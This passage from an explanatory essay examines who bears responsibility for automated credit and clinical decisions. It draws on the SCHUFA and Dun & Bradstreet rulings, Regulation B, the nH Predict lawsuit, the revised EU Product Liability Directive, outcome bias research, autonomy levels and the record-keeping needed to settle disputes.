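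The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. The ruling closes this gap in protection by placing the duty to explain on the company that controls the step. Such scoring is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

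Whether a score is a decision depends partly on how someone else uses it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. They set no numerical threshold, but a lender can measure its own reliance. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the cutoff. If loan officers approve only ten of them, the score looks decisive, but if they approve 400, they are evidently weighing other things. Even the low approval rate could mislead, because the officers may have had reasons other than the score for many refusals. A better test would be to have them assess a sample of files without the score.

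The SCHUFA ruling matters most when different organisations run different steps. If one lender runs the whole loan pipeline automatically, its refusal is an automated decision even without the ruling. A hospital that nearly always follows another company's triage score could face the same argument as lenders that use SCHUFA's scores, although the court ruled only on credit scoring.

### Explaining the decision to the person

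In February 2025, the court considered what such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

According to the CJEU's summary of the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The full trajectory that an investigator needs is therefore a poor explanation for a customer.

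The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example, where the system took a two-week payslip for a month's pay, the lender could write that it had recorded an income of $2,500 a month and would have approved her at $5,000, and she would spot the mistake. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right of access. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from that right.

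American law is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

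One of the sample reasons in Regulation B is "excessive obligations in relation to income". This would accurately explain why the lender refused the applicant with two payslips a month, but she couldn't tell from it that the lender had mistakenly halved her income.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they can't pick the nearest item from the sample list if it isn't the true reason. Circulars are only guidance, which the bureau can withdraw, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular doesn't remove it.

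### A predicted length of stay

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action filed in a Minnesota federal court in 2023, involves the same dispute in health care. It concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that the insurer used these estimates to stop paying for nursing-home care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and that its medical directors decide on coverage.

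SCHUFA said that the customers who used its score made the decisions. UnitedHealth was itself the user of the prediction, but it says that the prediction didn't determine its decisions. In both cases, much depends on how closely people followed the number. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day prediction, that margin is about five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgment.

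The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won more than 90% of the time. These figures suggest that the insurer had reason to examine denials that nobody had appealed, but they can't establish the program's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had described clinical staff and physicians as making coverage decisions, so the families could argue that the company broke a promise about who would decide, without first proving that a particular prediction was wrong. The ruling did not establish that their allegations were true.

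### Careless conduct and defective products

Under negligence law, courts consider whether someone took reasonable care, given what they knew or should have known at the time. In the earlier example, the morning dose was set before a higher creatinine result arrived at noon, so a doctor who approved the dose would have a good defence. If the higher result had already been in the chart, a court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have looked.

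Product liability concerns the product's safety, so a developer can be liable for a defective system even after building and testing it with reasonable care. This helps a patient who can't find out which engineer or manager made a careless choice.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. A company whose dose calculator accepts undated weights from another company's extraction tool might therefore struggle to argue that it isn't responsible for the bad input.

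A patient who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protects trade secrets. The directive also has several presumptions in the patient's favour, which the developer can try to rebut:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered | The product was defective |
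| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

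The presumption about typical harm could matter a lot in dosing cases. In the earlier example, the chance that the wrong dose caused a particular bleed was only about one in three, so a patient who had to prove that the dose more likely than not caused the bleed would lose. Under the directive, a court could presume causation because bleeding is typical of too much blood thinner. The developer would probably respond with the same statistics, and the court would have to decide whether they rebut the presumption.

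If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. The directive doesn't help a rejected borrower, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

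### Why hindsight distorts blame

Deciding whether a step was reasonable is harder once people know that the patient died. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor had to decide whether to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients who had the operation died from it.

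The students rated such decisions more highly when they turned out well than when they turned out badly. They understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the result gave them no reason to think the doctor had overlooked something. The students the researchers asked agreed that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes still affected those ratings.

Specialists also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases that came in two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. An expert witness is likely to judge the same dosing step more harshly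 after a fatal bleed than after a bruise.

Outcomes still provide some evidence when a reviewer hasn't seen the record. Suppose 10% of patients receive a dose based on a faulty step, and 4% of them bleed, compared with 2% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, four will bleed after a faulty step and 18 after sound ones. A bleed therefore raises the chance of a faulty step from 10% to 18%. That is a good reason to check the record, but not to blame anyone.

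Hospitals can reduce the bias by giving reviewers the record only up to the disputed step and mixing in similar cases that ended well. Reviewers would learn the outcomes only after writing down their judgments. Courts can't hide the injury from a judge, but lawyers could commission expert opinions this way.

### Proposals for dividing responsibility

One approach is to settle beforehand who has authority over each action. The five-level scale from Liu and Liu, described earlier, does this by asking whether the system can carry out an action and whether a person has to authorise it for the particular case. The table shows who would settle the patient's dose at each level:

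| Level | What the system does | Who settles this patient's dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0, informational support | Displays her weight and creatinine | The doctor |
| A1, advisory support | Suggests a dose | The doctor |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order and waits | The doctor, by authorising it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Releases the order if it falls within set limits | The system, within limits that people approved |
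| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts her dose as new results arrive | The system, over many decisions |

Liu and Liu classify a particular task and action in its workflow, so one product can be at several levels. A hospital might let the system order a repeat blood test by itself but require a doctor to authorise every change of dose. They also want a written "automation scope of practice" that records what the system may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that links this authority to evidence from the setting where the hospital uses it. If the supporting conditions fail, for example when the laboratory feed is down, the system should lose some of its authority.

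The scale describes authority, not legal fault, but it indicates where an inquiry should start. At A2, investigators would examine the doctor's authorisation, which Liu and Liu say must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, no doctor approved the dose, so investigators would examine the decisions of whoever set the limits and judged the evidence sufficient. Nobody has tested whether different people would assign the same action to the same level.

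The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework is based on the principle that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. A hospital using the dosing system would have to answer them separately for extracting values, choosing a dose and releasing an order, because good evidence for one step is not evidence for the others.

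Later that month, the association published a separate framework on liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticises indemnification clauses. Such clauses can make a hospital or practice pay for claims against the vendor. The AMA has an interest in the result because it had already committed to seeking limits on physicians' liability for using AI, but its concern about contracts is reasonable. The piece in American Banker describes vendor contracts that cap liability at 12 months of fees, and warns that insurers can now exclude generative AI from standard policies. A lender could then bear nearly all the cost of an extraction error that only the vendor could have fixed.

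### What a step record must hold

Any of these arrangements depends on being able to establish what happened. For the patient who got the full dose, a useful record of the dosing steps would contain:

| Item | Example | Dispute it helps to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, with source, date and unit | 66 kg, 11 months old; creatinine 0.9 mg/dL, ten weeks old | Whether the system used outdated values |
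| Other values available then | 60 kg and 1.0 mg/dL, both current | Whether the right values were in the chart |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the formula and the dosing table | Whether an update introduced the fault, and who released it |
| Output | Clearance of 51.9; full dose | Whether the error arose in this step or a later one |
| Confidence | Clearance only 1.9 above the cutoff; result changes with current inputs | Whether the system should have escalated the case |
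| Approver | Name, role, what the screen displayed and any changes made | Whether the doctor could have noticed |
| Time | Proposed at 09:02:10, approved at 09:02:14 | What anyone could have known, and whether the review was real |

Developers often forget the second item. A log of only the values the system used can show that 66 kg came from the chart, but not that the chart also contained a current weight. The hospital could save a copy of the relevant part of the chart, or keep a history that lets it reconstruct the chart as it was at any moment.

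A confidence figure is useful only if someone has checked it against results. If the system labels a thousand extractions "95% sure" and 200 of them are wrong, the developer cannot use the label as a defence, though a doctor who relied on it may be able to. The model's written explanation also belongs in the record, as evidence of what the doctor read.

The record also has to be kept long enough for a patient to use it in a lawsuit. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is far shorter than the time she may have to sue. The Product Liability Directive generally gives her three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant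 still has, so a company that deletes its logs after six months could leave her with little to request and could also lose evidence that would have cleared it.

### Blame without control

Requiring a doctor or loan officer to approve each decision puts someone on record as responsible, but she may take the blame for a system she couldn't control. Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

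Workload alone can make an approval meaningless. A pharmacist who has to approve 300 orders in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. If checking the source and date of every input takes three minutes per order, checking all 300 would take 15 hours. She would have to approve many orders without checking them or leave patients waiting.

Organisations also have a reason to add human approvers who never change the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might hope to avoid it by having an officer click "confirm". The SCHUFA judgment makes this less likely to work, at least for scores bought from another company, because the score can count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

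*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of predictive and agentic systems, argues that human oversight is most meaningful before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and less so as a nominal final review. If the hospital required approval only before such actions, and 60 of the pharmacist's 300 orders qualified, she would have eight minutes for each. But the hospital would have to answer for releasing the other 240 without her approval.

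*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest. This is more honest than asking a clinician to sign for decisions she has no time to examine. However, it works only if the criteria pick out the safe cases, and an outdated patient weight can make a dangerous case look routine. Whoever sets the criteria should therefore test them on cases with planted errors and answer for the results.

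Neither reply would excuse an approver from every mistake, and patients would be worse off if it did. A fairer rule would hold approvers responsible for what they had the information, time and authority to correct. If the doctor's screen hid the old weight, the developer and the hospital should answer for that design. If it showed the old weight and its date beside the current weight, and she had time to read them and the authority to change the dose, she shares responsibility for the order.
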